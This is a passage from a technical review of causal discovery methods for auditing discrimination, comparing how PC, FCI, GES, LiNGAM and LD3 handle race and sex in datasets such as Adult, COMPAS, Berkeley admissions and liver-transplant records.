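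None of these replies requires changing a person's race. Researchers likewise estimate the effects of smoking without forcing anyone to smoke, by comparing people who are otherwise similar. Weinberger requires only that race can vary independently of the other variables that describe a person. This is plausible in a graph with few other variables, but less so as the analyst adds variables closely related to race.

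### Which reply fits which records

Manipulating "being female" could mean several quite different things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims*. The relevant meaning depends on how the records came about.

| Records | Who supplied the race entry | What a direct arrow from race could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Usually a household member answering a census interviewer | Everything associated with race that affects income and is not in the other columns |
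| Traffic-stop forms (search, citation or arrest) | The officer who made the stop | The effect of perceived race on what the officer did next |
| COMPAS data (risk score) | The sheriff's office | The influence of questionnaire answers that are missing from the data |

In the Adult dataset, race is better understood as a bundle, or as a summary of detailed features, than as perceived race, because there is no single decision-maker whose perception could be the treatment. But an arrow from race then does not show which element mattered.

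Police forms fit the perceived-race reply well, because the officer who recorded the driver's race also decided what to do next. Kohler-Hausmann describes a federal case against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, in which the government's expert used 20,059 such forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on what happened after a stop. In 2015 the judge found the analysis unconvincing, partly because it did not control for how serious each driver's conduct was. But officers assess conduct after seeing the driver, so a biased officer might describe the same behaviour as more serious when the driver is Latino. Recorded seriousness would then be a mediator, and controlling for it would hide part of the discrimination.

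Software calculates the COMPAS score from a questionnaire that does not ask about race. Nobody's perception of the defendant enters the formula directly, although an official's perception may affect some of the answers. The problem of manipulation does not arise for the answers themselves, because anyone with access to the software could change one and recalculate the score. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend a similar approach for prediction algorithms in general. They separate the protected attribute from its proxies, such as names or the languages spoken at home, and test whether intervening on a proxy would change the prediction.

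### Decisions and behaviour

Admission to Berkeley was a decision, and so is a risk score, in the sense that someone designed the formula and could change it. Re-arrest depends on whether the person offended, whether anyone reported it and whether the police made an arrest, none of which the score's designers decide. An arrow from race to re-arrest could exist even if nobody had built a risk score, so the arrow alone is not evidence that the score discriminates.

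Suppose 40% of released defendants in each of two groups reoffend. Police re-arrest 60% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second. The re-arrest rates are then 24% and 16%, and a discovery algorithm with enough data would draw an edge between group and re-arrest, even though the groups reoffend at the same rate. A risk score trained on these records would rate the first group as riskier. Later arrests would seem to confirm these ratings, because the same policing produced both sets of records.

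This is a realistic concern for offences the police find mainly by looking for them. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied drug crime in Oakland, California, where survey-based estimates suggested drug use was similar across racial groups. They ran a predictive policing algorithm on the city's police records and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. Arrests for violent offences probably track behaviour more closely, since victims report many of these offences, but the arrests still depend on who calls the police and whom the police believe.

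The distinction also affects how to judge an algorithm that replaces human decisions. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose comparing the total effect of the protected attribute on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's predictions. If belonging to a minority lowered the approval rate by 8 percentage points under loan officers and by 11 under the algorithm, the algorithm would have increased the effect by 3 points. This comparison makes sense only when both outcomes are decisions of the same kind. Comparing race's effect on a risk score with its effect on re-arrest would treat re-arrest as if it were a judge's earlier decision.

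### Errors and coarse categories

Random errors in the protected attribute make discrimination harder to detect. If two groups are the same size and 10% of each are recorded as belonging to the other, a true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 4 in the data. Detecting the gap reliably then requires about 7,300 records instead of about 4,700.

Errors in a mediator can have the opposite effect and create the appearance of direct discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes, whatever their group. High incomes are more common in the majority (60%) than in the minority (40%), so the overall gap in approvals is 10 points, all of it indirect. Now suppose the data record income wrongly for 20% of the people at each income level in each group:

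| Recorded income | Majority approved | Minority approved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72.9% | 66.4% | 6.5 |
| Low | 43.6% | 37.1% | 6.5 |

The lender used correct incomes and ignored group membership. But recorded income accounts for only about a third of the gap, so an analyst who controlled for it would find a direct effect of 6.5 points, above Zhang, Wu and Wu's limit. With enough data, PC would keep a direct edge from group to approval, as it does with a binned mediator. Any mediator can cause the same error if it is recorded less accurately than the decision-maker measured it.

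Race categories can be inaccurate even when everyone chooses the right one. The Adult dataset has five: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Eskimo, and Other. It has no category for Hispanic people, and its country-of-birth column identifies only some of those born abroad. The COMPAS data have a Hispanic category, so the same person could be recorded as "White" in Adult and "Hispanic" in COMPAS.

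Researchers often combine the categories further. Rho and colleagues compare African-American defendants with all others, which groups Hispanic defendants with white ones. Plečko and Bareinboim compare white with non-white defendants, which groups Hispanic defendants with Black ones. The effects of "race" reported in the two studies are therefore for different contrasts. Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that researchers state which conception of race they are using, whom they consulted about it and what is lost by coding it as a single variable.

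### Adult and COMPAS as benchmarks

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues argued that researchers should stop relying on the Adult dataset, partly because its outcome is whether someone earns more than $50,000. In 1994, that income was at about the 76th percentile in the US overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A causal graph of Adult therefore concerns who reaches a fairly high income, and could miss discrimination among people who earn much less. Ding and colleagues found that the choice of income threshold affected how fairness methods performed, and they released larger datasets from recent census surveys in which researchers can set the threshold themselves.

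The COMPAS data contain a processing error. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years, but Matias Barenstein reported in 2019 that it had applied this rule only to people who did not reoffend. This raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from about 36% to 45%. The error matters for causal discovery because it made inclusion in the data depend on the outcome, a form of selection. It could also affect studies that use only the risk scores, because the extra reoffenders may have had higher scores.

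Michelle Bao, Angela Zhou and colleagues argued more broadly in 2021 that datasets like COMPAS contain many measurement errors and biases, and that researchers often use them to compare fairness methods without considering how the criminal justice system works. Better results on such a benchmark may therefore have little to do with treating defendants more fairly. *Causal Humility* uses the Adult dataset more modestly, to show how discovery algorithms can disagree, and doesn't present any of their graphs as a definitive account of income inequality.

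## What different algorithms find in the same dataset

Several studies have compared discovery algorithms on the same records. Binkytė and colleagues went furthest by also calculating how much discrimination each graph implied. They ran PC, FCI, GES and the Suppes-Bayes network, with the same tiers throughout and a significance threshold of 0.01.

The first tests used synthetic data from a known linear model with six variables and seven arrows. On 100,000 records with Gaussian noise, PC, FCI and GES all found the correct equivalence class, with four edges directed and three undirected. LiNGAM, which needs non-Gaussian noise, got the graph wrong, but it recovered every arrow when the noise was uniform. With uniform noise, lowering its cut-off for weak arrows from 0.05 to 0.03 added a false arrow.

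### Four algorithms on COMPAS and Adult

For COMPAS, Binkytė and colleagues used five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences and reoffending. For Adult, they used seven: age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours and income. They announced three real datasets but reported only these two. They left out LiNGAM because both datasets mix categorical and numerical variables.

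They treated age and sex as proxies in COMPAS, and age and marital status as proxies in Adult. The explaining variables were prior offences and education. They counted any path through an explaining variable as explained, even if it also passed through a proxy. Where an algorithm left edges undirected, they calculated the effects for each permitted direction and reported the range. Effects below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women.

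| Algorithm | COMPAS: direct edge from race? | COMPAS: effect through proxies | Adult: direct edge from sex? | Adult: effect through proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | Yes | −6.4 to +9.6 | No | −0.3 to +18.4 |
| FCI | Yes | 0 | No | −0.3 to +18.4 |
| GES | No | −1.8 to +8.4 | No | +11.9 or more |
| Suppes-Bayes | No | 0 | Yes | No figure given |

The total effect of race on reoffending ranged from 5.0 points on the FCI graph to 12.5 on some versions of the PC and GES graphs. The total effect of sex on income varied less, from 15.7 to 19.6 points on the GES graph. Binkytė and colleagues conclude that small differences between graphs can change a verdict on discrimination. They are most concerned about the direct edge because they regard any direct effect as discriminatory.

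No algorithm was consistently more likely than the others to find a direct edge. The Suppes-Bayes network found none in COMPAS but was the only one to find one in Adult.

### Which of these graphs are possible

PC left two edges undirected in the COMPAS graph, race — age and race — sex, and drew no edge between age and sex. There are four ways to direct the two edges:

| Race and age | Race and sex | In PC's equivalence class? | Effect through proxies |
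|---|---|---|---|
| race → age | race → sex | Yes | +9.6 |
| age → race | race → sex | Yes | −6.4 |
| race → age | sex → race | Yes | −1.8 |
| age → race | sex → race | No | 0 |

Binkytė and colleagues rightly exclude the last row because it would make race a new unshielded collider. In the first two rows, reversing only the age edge changes the result from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour.

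None of the three graphs that PC permits can be true. Each has an arrow from race to age, from race to sex, or both, and a person's race influences neither. PC rules out the only combination without such an arrow.

FCI returned that combination. A hidden common cause would also produce its arrowheads at race, so they do not have to mean that age and sex cause race. FCI's graph is therefore the only one of these that fits what everyone knows about race, age and sex, and it gives the lowest total effect, 5.0 points. The other 7.5 points of the gap come from treating differences in age and sex between the groups of defendants as if race had caused them, so most of the reported range is not real uncertainty about discrimination.

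PC and FCI also differ on whether age and sex are independent. FCI's graph implies that they are independent when nothing is held fixed, whereas PC's implies that they are independent only when race is held fixed. A single test of independence between age and sex would help to settle this.

Some of the estimates are doubtful whichever graph is right. The figure of −6.4 is meant to be the effect of race through sex alone, which is roughly the difference in the share of men between the groups multiplied by the difference in reoffending between men and women. If men reoffended 20 points more often, the share of men would have to differ by 32 points to produce that figure. In ProPublica's data, men make up roughly four fifths of both Black and white defendants, so the effect through sex can be only about one point. The estimates also don't add up, since the effect is −6.4 through sex and −1.8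 through age, but +9.6 through both together. Binkytė and colleagues describe the reversal as a form of Simpson's paradox, but unstable estimates seem a likelier cause.

Their account of the GES graph also has a gap. They mention one undirected edge, between race and age, but also report a result for the graph with sex → race. If GES had already directed the edge from race to sex, the graph with sex → race is outside the equivalence class.

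The paper lists two undecided edges in the PC and FCI graphs for Adult, one between sex and age and one between education and marital status. It also notes, correctly, that the second edge can only run towards marital status, because the reverse would create a new collider at education. That edge is therefore already decided. The tiers give age → education, and age and marital status apparently have no edge between them, so Meek's rule 1 gives education → marital status. Only the edge between sex and age is open. The highest figures for Adult, 19.6 points in total and 18.4 through proxies, both require sex to influence age.

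With the impossible arrow removed, PC and GES nearly agree on the size of the indirect effect in Adult but disagree completely about what kind of effect it is:

| Graph, with age → sex | Through proxies | Explained | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC and FCI | −0.3 | +13.2 | +12.9 |
| GES | +11.9 | 0 | +11.9 |

The PC and FCI graphs include an arrow from sex to education, but the GES graph doesn't. Under the rule for mixed paths, any effect that passes through education then counts as explained, even if it goes on to pass through marital status. But the path sex → education → income accounts for only 1.6 points, so the path through education and then marital status would have to account for most of the remaining 11.6. If the effects are linear, education would have to affect income about seven times as much through marital status as it does directly. More likely, the calculation attributed to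 education an effect that belongs to marital status.

### The same dataset in other hands

In October 2026, *Causal Humility* ran PC, GES and FCI on a larger set of Adult's columns, including race, occupation and family role. It looked for directed paths to income from race, sex, age and marital status. PC drew a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through marital status, family role, type of employer and hours. GES also drew the direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race. In FCI's graph, the only fully directed path to income from any of the four attributes started at marital status.

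No path from a protected attribute to income was fully directed in all three graphs. *Causal Humility* treats the question as unresolved and argues that no single output can justify a definite claim about a discriminatory path. It proposes recording such disagreements on a form called a Causal Card.

Requiring a fully directed path in FCI's graph is a strict test, especially for the attributes that matter most. FCI usually establishes that X causes Y by first finding another variable with an arrowhead at X. Nothing in Adult influences sex, race or age, so FCI can rarely find such a variable for them. It can find one more easily for marital status, which has causes in the data. An edge that FCI leaves unresolved is compatible with PC's arrow, so the two algorithms do not contradict each other here. Assuming that nothing causes a person's sex would probably resolve some of these edges.

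The conflict with the earlier study is more serious:

| Study of Adult | Algorithm | Direct edge from sex to income? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all attributes reduced to two values | PC | Yes |
| Binkytė and colleagues | PC, FCI and GES | No |
| Binkytė and colleagues | Suppes-Bayes | Yes |
| *Causal Humility* | PC and GES | Yes |
| *Causal Humility* | FCI | Unresolved |

Extra columns cannot explain this difference. If sex and income are independent given, for example, education and marital status, adding other columns to the file does not change that, and a correct PC run on the larger set would still remove the edge. At least one of the results must therefore come from a test error, or from a difference in the test, the threshold or the coding of the variables. *Causal Humility* gives no threshold and mentions no tiers, so it is hard to tell which. The family-role column may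 also contribute, since it almost determines sex among married people.

PC's accuracy on Adult also looks mixed against a reference graph. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) compared repeated PC runs with a published graph of 13 features and 38 edges. PC found 28 of the 38 edges and gave 19 of them the right direction. Guessing directions at random would get about 14 of the 28 right. On student performance data, which has more features and far fewer records, PC found only 8 of 26 edges with the right direction. The paper calls the reference graphs the ground truth, but nobody knows the true causes of income in Adult, so some of PC's apparent errors may be errors in the reference.

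### A graph from a medical expert

The heart-failure study, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (March 2026), used a benchmark of the same kind, drawn up with a medical expert. The protected attribute is gender and the outcome is death. With 13 variables there are 78 possible edges, of which the expert's graph has 27. An algorithm that picked edges at random would therefore be right about a third of the time, which gives a baseline that the study doesn't report:

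| Algorithm | Edges proposed | Edges in the expert's graph | Expected from random picks | Share of the 27 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC and FCI (same edges) | 11 | 7 | 3.8 | 26% |
| GES | 7 | 6 | 2.4 | 22% |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 4.5 | 37% |

All four algorithms did better than chance, but not by much in absolute terms. A graph with no edges would have 27 errors on this measure, compared with 24 for PC and 20 for LiNGAM.

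The study calculated the effects of gender on death under the expert's graph and under FCI's. The direct effect was −6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph and +3.2 under FCI's, and the indirect effect was −4.5 and +5.0. These reversals mean little because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points. The data from 299 patients could not establish the sign of either effect, even if the expert's graph were correct.

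In FCI's graph, the only mediator left was ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Every other variable moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect. The standard deviations also fell below 10 points, probably because the calculation had fewer mediators to model. They assume that the graph is right, so smaller ones don't show that FCI's estimates are more trustworthy. Leaving out real mediators can make a wrong estimate look precise.

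### Do fairness practices survive a change of graph?

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, asked a more practical question. Developers often follow rules of thumb, such as dropping the protected attribute before training a classifier. If the data fit several causal graphs, does the same advice work under all of them? The study covered six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and proceeded as follows:

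1. Learn a CPDAG with PC, GES or SIMY (a score-based method that searches exhaustively), and list every graph in the equivalence class.
2. Fit a statistical model to each graph, draw 1,000 versions with slightly different arrow strengths, and generate new data from them.
3. Discard generated records that look too unlike the originals.
4. Train classifiers with and without the fairness practice, and search for two generated datasets on which the practice has opposite effects.

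They measured bias as the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a good outcome for whom the classifier predicts one.

The equivalence classes varied a good deal in size. On the Adult dataset, PC's class contained 32 graphs, while GES's and SIMY's contained 4 each. The data generated from the graphs also varied in how realistic they were. On a dataset of law students, 65% of the records generated from GES's graphs passed the similarity check, compared with none from PC's.

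Few of the practices Monjezi and colleagues tested were robust. Dropping the protected attribute reduced bias on some generated datasets and increased it on others. Choosing which other attributes to keep by limiting false positives was fairly robust, more so than the alternative ways of choosing them. Of two methods that adjust a classifier's decisions after training, one was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and the other in 2. They found no training settings that were reliably fair or unfair.

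The reported sizes of these effects may be unreliable. The text reports that dropping sex on Adult reduces bias by 0.13 under one graph and increases it by 0.09 under another, but the results table gives different figures. The search also selects the most contradictory pair from thousands of draws, so it will tend to pick out chance variation.

The study is good evidence that advice based on one dataset can fail on a slightly different one, but it provides little evidence about whether the direction of the arrows matters. Equivalent graphs can generate exactly the same data, and a classifier's bias depends only on the data, so reversing an arrow within an equivalence class cannot by itself change whether a practice works. The differences the study reports must come from the fitted models, which assume linear effects and particular types of noise, and from the varying arrow strengths. Every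 pair reported for the most robust selection method came from a single graph with different strengths.

It also used no tiers. In one of the GES graphs for Adult, occupation influences gender. Monjezi and colleagues defend this on the grounds that occupations shape how society perceives gender. That may be true, but the dataset records sex as entered on a census form, and a person's job did not determine that entry.

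### Where the disagreement comes from

These studies mix several kinds of disagreement, which call for different remedies.

| Source | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Turning race — age in PC's COMPAS graph | Background knowledge, but not more records |
| Threshold | PC keeps race → reoffending and GES omits it | Estimating the effect instead of relying on the edge |
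| Sample size | 299 heart-failure patients | More records |
| Assumptions | LiNGAM with Gaussian noise | Checking the assumption, or a method that does not need it |
| Variables and coding | Family role in Adult | Removing redundant columns and using finer categories |

The direct edge in COMPAS may well depend on the algorithms' thresholds. With 6,000 records, roughly the size of the COMPAS data, GES's BIC score favours adding an arrow that needs one parameter only if its p-value is below about 0.003. PC's threshold, α, was 0.01. An association with a p-value of 0.005 would therefore give an edge in PC's graph but not in GES's. If the threshold is the reason, PC's edge should disappear as α falls from 0.01 towards 0.003. Binkytė and colleagues also suspect the threshold, but they report results for only one value.

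Sample size is a less likely explanation for Adult, which has tens of thousands of records, although some of its subgroups are small.

### What disagreement and agreement show

If two algorithms contradict each other about an edge, at least one of them is wrong. PC and GES rely on the same main assumptions, and if those hold, both return the same equivalence class given enough data. If they still disagree as the number of records grows, the problem is probably a shared assumption, such as that there are no hidden causes, or the way the test and the score model the data. Running both on samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 30,000 people from Adult could show whether their graphs converge.

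Agreement between algorithms is weaker evidence than it looks. PC and FCI begin with the same independence tests, which helps explain why they found the same edges in the heart-failure data, including four that the expert's graph lacks. PC and GES use different methods, but both fail when effects cancel, as in the interview-training example. Every algorithm run on Adult also uses data from the same selected group of people.

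On the Adult dataset, PC, FCI and GES agreed in Binkytė and colleagues' study that sex has no direct effect on income, but PC and GES agreed in *Causal Humility* that it does. An auditor who had seen only one of these studies could have cited the algorithms' agreement as support for a direct effect or against one, depending on the study.

Agreement between algorithms is stronger evidence when they could have failed for different reasons. If LiNGAM and PC gave an edge the same direction in continuous data, that would be encouraging because they infer direction differently. This comparison isn't possible for race, sex and most decisions, which are categorical.

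### Checks that do not need the true graph

The most common check is resampling. The analyst draws many datasets of the original size from the records, at random and with replacement, runs the algorithm on each, and counts how often each edge appears. An edge that appears in only half of the runs depends heavily on which records were drawn.

An edge that appears in nearly all resamples may still be wrong. In the Berkeley data, PC keeps the edge between gender and admission at a threshold of 0.01, and GES omits it. A standard approximation suggests that PC would keep the edge in about 83% of resamples and GES in about 2%, so both results would look fairly stable even though they contradict each other. Resampling shows how much a result depends on which applicants are in the dataset, but not whether the threshold or the assumptions are suitable.

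Bootstrapping also exaggerates dependence. At a threshold of 0.001, PC removes the Berkeley edge from the real data but would keep it in about 60% of resamples, because each resample carries over the chance differences in the original data and adds new ones. Drawing smaller samples without replacement reduces this problem but also loses some statistical power.

A falsification test checks whether the independences that a graph implies hold in data the algorithm has not seen. Because some will fail by chance, Eulig and colleagues proposed in 2023 to compare the graph with many copies whose variable names have been shuffled, and see whether the original fails fewer tests.

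The weakness of this approach is that a dense graph has almost no testable implications. The paths that Binkytė and colleagues list for PC's COMPAS graph account for nine of the ten possible edges, so the only testable implication is that age and sex are independent given race. The graph could easily pass that test, which would not show whether race influences reoffending. A sparse graph has more implications to test. For example, GES's graph of Adult has no arrow from sex to income, so one can test whether the two are independent given the causes of income in the graph, and estimate the size of any difference that remains.

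Another check is to run the algorithm on different subsets of the columns and see whether the results are compatible. Faller and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 and called it self-compatibility. In their simulations, algorithms whose outputs conflicted more often also tended to make more errors. The conflicting results for sex and income in Adult are an accidental example, but the test and the coding may also have differed. A proper check would change only the columns.

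Analysts can also use background knowledge to test an algorithm. If they know the order of events, they can run the algorithm without the tiers and count how many arrows point backwards in time. If a third of the arrows between tiers are impossible, there is little reason to trust the ones within tiers. The final analysis should still use the tiers.

When there is a reference graph, it is essential to compare an algorithm's results with random guessing. Anne Helby Petersen called for such negative controls in 2024 because an algorithm can seem accurate just by proposing many edges when the reference graph has many. The random baseline for the heart-failure study is a simple example of such a control.

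Reference graphs usually come from experts, but experts disagree as well. *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) used data on a group of Danish men followed from 1953 to 2017. Two experts drew models from theory, and a version of PC with tiers learned others from the data. The algorithm recovered only some of the experts' arrows and did best on those the experts were most confident about. The researchers then reviewed the arrows that only the algorithm had proposed and judged most of them plausible. Bang and colleagues, citing this work, describe considerable disagreement among the experts and between the experts and the algorithm.

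The finding about confidence is encouraging, since the algorithm had no information about which arrows the experts were sure of. The later review is weaker evidence, because people can usually think of a reason for an arrow once they see it. A stricter test would mix the algorithm's arrows with invented ones and ask experts to rate them without knowing which were which. This would be especially useful for arrows that start at race or sex, because people often have firm views about them before seeing any data.

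Another response is to learn only part of the graph. Maasch and colleagues, who also found that full graphs can lead to conflicting conclusions about fairness, designed LD3 to do this.

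## Judging fairness from part of a graph or from a set of graphs

Most fairness questions concern only part of a causal graph. To tell whether a protected attribute directly influences an outcome, one needs to know the outcome's direct causes, but not, for example, whether education influences marital status or the reverse. To predict an outcome without any influence from the attribute, one needs to know only which variables the attribute affects. Some methods therefore learn only the part of the graph they need. Others leave some arrows unknown and check their answer under every graph that remains possible.

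### How LD3 works

LD3, short for "local discovery for direct discrimination", looks for the direct causes of the outcome. Maasch and colleagues start with the attribute, the outcome and a list of other variables whose roles are unknown. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Discard every variable that is independent of both the attribute and the outcome.
2. Discard every variable that is associated with the outcome, but independent of it once the attribute is held fixed.
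3. Set aside every variable that is independent of the attribute, but associated with it once the outcome is held fixed. The outcome must then be a collider between the two, so the variable is a separate cause of the outcome.
4. Test each remaining variable against the outcome, holding fixed the attribute, the variables set aside in step 3 and all the other remaining variables. If the two are still associated, the variable is a direct cause.
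5. Run a similar test on the variables set aside in step 3, to find which of them are direct causes.
6. Test the attribute against the outcome, holding fixed the direct causes from step 4. If they are still associated, report a direct edge.

In a study of sex and hiring, step 1 would remove an applicant's star sign, and step 2 would remove a first name that the employer never saw. Step 3 would set aside the number of vacancies that month. Work experience, which may differ between the sexes and affect hiring, would reach step 4.

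LD3 runs at most five tests for each variable other than the attribute and the outcome, plus the final test. With 11 variables in total, the maximum is 46 tests. For PC, the bound given earlier was 6,050 tests even if no variable had more than three neighbours. However, LD3's tests in step 4 are weaker because they hold many variables fixed at once. If eight two-valued variables reach that step, each test divides the records into 256 groups, so 6,000 records leave about 23 people per group. A test that weak can miss a mediator. LD3 would then not hold that mediator fixed in step 6, and would count the attribute's influence through it as direct.

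Besides faithfulness, LD3 relies on two conditions. The outcome must not cause any other recorded variable, which is easy to defend when the outcome is a final decision. The records must also include every direct cause of the outcome, which is less demanding than causal sufficiency. For example, a family's wealth can influence schooling and neighbourhood without being recorded, as long as it affects the lender's decision only through recorded variables.

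Under these two conditions, one could skip the discovery and hold every other variable fixed. Maasch and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that it made the estimated effect much less precise. In a simulated linear system, the estimate's variance was 7.8 to 9.6 times higher than with the variables LD3 selected. So LD3's main contribution is to choose a smaller set of variables, and the causal conclusion comes largely from the two conditions.

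On the Berkeley data, LD3 would classify department as a direct cause of admission and then test whether gender and admission are independent within departments. That test has a p-value of 0.0028, so LD3 would report a direct edge at a threshold of 0.01 and none at 0.001. LD3 avoids the problem of directing the arrows, but it is as sensitive to the threshold as PC. If Kruskal was right that state of residence influenced admission, the second condition fails.

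### The weighted controlled direct effect

An edge does not show how large an effect is. To measure it, Maasch and colleagues use the controlled direct effect, which compares the two groups when everybody's mediators have the same value m:

CDE(m) = E[Y | do(a₁, m)] − E[Y | do(a₀, m)]

Unlike the natural direct effect, the controlled version doesn't require anyone to work out what mediators people would have had as members of the other group, so it needs fewer untestable assumptions. But it can have a different value for each m. The weighted controlled direct effect averages these values over the whole population:

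WCDE = Σ CDE(m) × P(m)

In the Berkeley admissions data, if there are no hidden confounders, the controlled direct effect of being a woman on admission ranges from −3.8 percentage points in department E to +20.3 in department A. The average effect is +4.3 points if departments are weighted by their total number of applicants. The natural direct effect is +7.1 points because it weights departments by the number of men who applied. Of these two averages, only the natural direct effect would count as discrimination under Zhang, Wu and Wu's limit of 5 points.

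If the weighted effect is not zero, the attribute must influence the outcome directly for at least one value of the mediators. A weighted effect of zero does not rule out direct influence, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average, as they did for young and old applicants at the hypothetical startup. Maasch and colleagues advise caution about zero values for this reason. A chi-squared test in step 6 could still detect the edge, since it ignores the signs of the differences.

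### Race and COMPAS scores

Maasch and colleagues applied LD3, PC and another local method, LDECC, to COMPAS data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. They used thresholds of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, and studied the risk score and actual reoffending within two years.

All three methods found a direct edge from race to the COMPAS score at every threshold, and the weighted controlled direct effect was significantly different from zero. LD3 also identified juvenile delinquency as a direct cause of the score at every threshold, which agrees with the developer's statement that COMPAS takes it into account. PC and LDECC never identified it as a direct cause.

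Another reason to doubt the edge from race is that the score comes from a questionnaire that does not ask about race. Some of the answers are missing from the dataset, which violates LD3's second condition. Suppose that having friends with a criminal record raises the score by one point, and that 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants with the same recorded history report such friends. Black defendants would then score 0.2 points higher on average than white defendants with the same recorded history. With enough data, LD3 would report a direct edge from race to the score.

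Maasch and colleagues note that unobserved variables might account for some of the effect. Rho and colleagues, who allowed for hidden causes, found no arrow from race to the score. The edge suggests that the recorded columns do not explain the whole racial gap, but it doesn't show that COMPAS would give different scores to two people with identical answers.

For reoffending within two years, LD3 found no significant direct effect of race at any threshold (p-values of 0.87, 0.68 and 0.77). PC and LDECC gave p-values near zero in some runs and above 0.4 in others, because the threshold changed which variables they held fixed. LD3's stability is a point in its favour, although three runs on the same records are not independent confirmations. Its conclusion is still weak, because a large p-value does not establish that an effect is zero. The dataset also lacks information on work, housing and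 policing, which all affect reoffending, and missing causes can hide a direct effect or make one appear where none exists.

### Sex and liver transplants

The US waiting list for donor livers ranks patients by criteria including medical urgency, compatibility and location. The main measure of urgency is the MELD score, which is based on blood tests. Maasch and colleagues studied whether a patient's sex influenced the chance of receiving a liver, using records of 21,101 adults from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022.

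LD3 found a direct edge from sex to the outcome in every setting, with p-values below 0.005. The other direct causes it found included the initial MELD score, age and region, all of which the official policy uses. It also listed ethnicity, education and method of payment, which Maasch and colleagues think may deserve investigation.

PC and LDECC also found the edge from sex, but in most settings they left out known criteria such as the MELD score. PC drew arrows from weight and height to sex, and from blood type to age. LDECC showed the transplant as a cause of other variables, which cannot be right. PC took at least 2,295 times as long as LD3.

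The impossible arrows make the comparison look more one-sided than it is, because tiers would have ruled most of them out. LD3 cannot make the same mistakes because it draws no arrows between the other variables and assumes that the outcome has no effects. Leaving out the MELD score is a more serious failure, since the score is central to how the system allocates livers.

The edge from sex is hard to interpret because the records probably do not include every direct cause of receiving a liver. The initial MELD score does not capture how patients' scores change while they wait. Whether a donor liver fits depends on the sizes of the donor and the patient. The score is partly based on creatinine, a blood marker that tends to be lower in women than in men with equally poor kidney function. A woman may therefore be sicker than a man with the same score, and more likely to die or become too ill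 for surgery before a liver arrives. Maasch and colleagues cite a 2018 article by Allen and colleagues, *Reduced access to liver transplantation in women*, whose full title lists height, exceptions to the score and underestimated kidney function.

Each of these could produce a direct edge from sex even if no doctor took sex into account. Each would still be a reason to change the system, but the remedy might be a better score or different rules for matching organs by size. Maasch and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary indicators that need further analysis.

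### Predicting only from what the attribute does not influence

LD3 tests for discrimination in past outcomes, while Zuo and colleagues (2022) wanted to build counterfactually fair predictors. A predictor is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute, which are the variables that the attribute does not influence directly or indirectly.

In an MPDAG, the direction of some edges is unknown, so a variable may be a descendant of the protected attribute in some of the possible graphs and not in others. Zuo and colleagues sort variables into definite descendants, definite non-descendants and possible descendants. A variable can be a definite descendant even when every edge at the attribute is undirected. Suppose the graph contains religion — schooling → pay and religion — neighbourhood → pay, with no edge between schooling and neighbourhood. Arrows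 from both schooling and neighbourhood into religion would create a new unshielded collider, which the data have ruled out. At least one arrow must therefore leave religion, so pay is a descendant of religion in every possible graph.

Their general rule uses the attribute's neighbours on possible causal paths to a variable, excluding paths with shortcuts. The variable is a definite descendant if the attribute has an arrow into one of those neighbours, or if two of them are not adjacent. If there are no such paths, the variable is a definite non-descendant. There are no uncertain cases if the attribute has no causes in the graph.

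Zuo and colleagues tested two predictors on 100 random graphs of each size, with 1,000 records per graph. The strict predictor used only definite non-descendants, and the relaxed one also used possible descendants. They measured unfairness as the average change in the prediction when the attribute changes, and error as the root mean squared error.

| Variables used | Unfairness, 10 variables | Error, 10 variables | Unfairness, 40 variables | Error, 40 variables |
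|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.095 | 0.600 |
| All except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.075 | 0.601 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.009 | 0.755 |
| Strict | 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 0.800 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 | 0 | 0.766 |

With 10 variables, the strict predictor's error was 83% higher than that of a predictor using every variable. Most of this increase came from discarding every descendant, not from uncertainty about the graph, because a predictor that discarded the descendants in the true graph would still have had an error of 1.065.

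Removing unfairness raised prediction error much less on real records of 395 mathematics students, with sex as the protected attribute. In the graph learned by GES, sex influenced study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving out sex and these four variables reduced unfairness from 0.76 to zero and raised the error in predicting grades only from 3.49 to 3.51.

That zero is measured against the learned graph because the true graph is unknown. With 395 records and the usual BIC, a correlation must be about 0.16 for GES to detect it four times in five. GES may therefore miss a weaker influence of sex on another variable, and the "fair" predictor may still use that variable.

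### What happens when the graph is learned

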